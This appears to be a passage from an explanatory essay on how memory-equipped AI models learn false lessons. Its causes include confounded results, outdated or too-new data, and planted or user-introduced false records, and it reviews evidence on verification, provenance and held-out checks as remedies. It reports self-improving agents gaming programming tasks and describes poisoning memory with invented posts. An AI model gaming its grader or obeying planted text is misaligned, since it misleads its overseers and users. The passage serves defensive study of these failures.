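Even when a signal accurately measures the right thing, a model can draw the wrong conclusion if something other than its output caused the result. Suppose the shop's newsletter usually gets a 9% open rate. In the week before Christmas, it goes out with the model's subject line "A gift for every budget", and 13% of recipients open it. Customers open more emails from shops that week anyway. If the model doesn't take the holiday into account, it may store the rule "Mention gifts in the subject line".

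A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the holiday matters. Say that one in four of the model's subject lines is really better than the rest. In an ordinary month, a better line reaches 13% in 40% of cases, and any other line does so in 5%. The chance that the gift line is a better one would then be

0.25 · 0.40 / (0.25 · 0.40 + 0.75 · 0.05) = 0.73.

Before Christmas, a better line might reach 13% in 90% of cases and any other line in 70%. The chance is now

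0.25 · 0.90 / (0.25 · 0.90 + 0.75 · 0.70) = 0.30.

After seeing the result, a model that accounts for the holiday would raise its confidence in its rule only from 25% to 30%, but one that ignores the holiday would be 73% confident.

Suppose the owner had instead sent the gift line to a random 5,000 of her 10,000 addresses and a plain line to the other 5,000 on the same day, and the gift line had got 12.5% and the plain line 14.0%. The holiday raised both rates, so it can't explain the difference between them, which is about twice its standard error. The December newsletter did better than usual, but it probably would have done even better with the plain line.

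Once the rule is in memory, later results may not correct it. If the model mentions gifts every month, it never gets results for other kinds of line. A poor result in January would look like a seasonal fall, and another good December would seem to confirm the rule. A later model could question the explanation only if the memory kept the date and the holiday beside the 13%.

Researchers face the same difficulty with agents that improve themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a series of agents made by repeatedly rewriting the harness and selecting each new version by a numerical grade. The later agents gamed a separate set of programming tasks less often than the earlier ones, although the grade did not measure this. This is an encouraging exception to the pattern of more optimisation leading to more gaming. But each version combined many changes, and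 the study could not show which of them reduced the gaming.

### Old and planted information

A true record can become misleading as circumstances change. Suppose the shop's memory lists the usual open rate as 9%, based on 900 opens from 10,000 addresses. The owner then deletes 4,000 subscribers who never open anything, so the usual rate becomes 900 out of 6,000, or 15%. If the next newsletter gets 12%, opens have fallen from 900 to 720. A model that compares 12% with the stored 9% would record a success and repeat what it did.

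Out-of-date results lowered success in Liu and colleagues' chip-design experiment. Long-term memory has a further problem, because old and new notes can contradict each other and both remain in memory. Bensal and colleagues expect this to happen with the summaries that worked so well against sycophancy, because their version had no way to reconcile a new conversation with an old summary. Contradictions would build up as the history grew.

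Information can also be too new for the question. Suppose a model checks whether its investment advice in March was sound, and it finds an earnings figure that the company revised in June. The model would be judging the advice by information that nobody had in March. Cao and colleagues' agents often made a related mistake when they tested strategies on past data. Only 55 of the 120 sessions with tools passed the check that all the data came from before the cutoff. A useful record therefore needs both the date of an event and the date the information became available.

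Anyone who can write where a model looks for results may also be able to plant false information on purpose and influence what the model learns. For example, a competitor could post invented complaints about the shop's emails. A model that reads such a post once may give one bad answer, but if a memory process condenses the post into a rule, the false information can affect many later conversations. The rule also no longer shows that the information came from an anonymous stranger.

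Users can introduce false records too, deliberately or by mistake. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant agrees with a user who refers to a plausible memory that isn't in the assistant's store. If the assistant agrees and the harness saves the conversation, the false memory may enter the store.

The experiments on wrong tests and mistaken beliefs give only a rough idea of how models would cope with planted information. Chen and colleagues chose the false tests at random, while someone with a motive would choose falsehoods that were hard to detect or especially useful to them. A harness can reduce the risk by treating retrieved text as evidence, never as instructions. It can also store a rule about results only after a source that outsiders can't edit, such as the mailing service's own count, supports it.

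### Evidence for the remedies

The simplest precaution is to write a lesson only after a person or an automated check has verified the outcome. Tablan and colleagues' banking agent and the finance agent that practised with the evaluator's reports both did this, and both improved. But neither experiment included an agent that wrote its lessons early or learned from the user's approval, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Waiting also doesn't help if the check itself is faulty. For example, a harness that waited for the swapped tests to pass would store a lesson from a broken program.

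Recording where and when each piece of information originated should help with all of these faults. A later model could then distinguish a user's opinion from a measured result and see when a figure was last correct. In the closest experiment, adding the assistant's messages to Mem0's notes halved the sycophancy rate. But those messages were labelled as the user's, and the notes often recorded the mistake and its correction as one confused opinion of the user. The improvement came from keeping the correction, not from recording its source. Bensal and colleagues think it is more promising to keep the two speakers separate in the notes, but they did not test this.

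Checking held-out outcomes, which the model can't see while it works, is the best-supported way to detect false lessons. These checks showed that the table of stored outputs wasn't a compiler and that many faster graphics programs didn't speed up training. But they don't fix the problems they find, and the outcomes are no longer held out once the model learns from them. The finance agent received scores from the same checks on the same task for up to 132 sessions, and Cao and colleagues warn that such scores can leak information about the hidden strategy. A stricter test would freeze the agent's memory and try it on new strategies, since their generator can produce millions of them.

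Consumer assistants already let users read and correct at least part of what the harness stores about them. None of the experiments described here measured whether this prevents false lessons. Sycophancy fell sharply after users admitted a mistake, which suggests that explicit correction can work, although those users made the correction during the conversation, not by editing a stored note. Inspection should work best for facts the user knows, such as a cancelled trip. The shop owner can see that a note about her list of addresses is out of date, but if the memory records that customers like subject lines about gifts, she may be misled for the same reason the model was.
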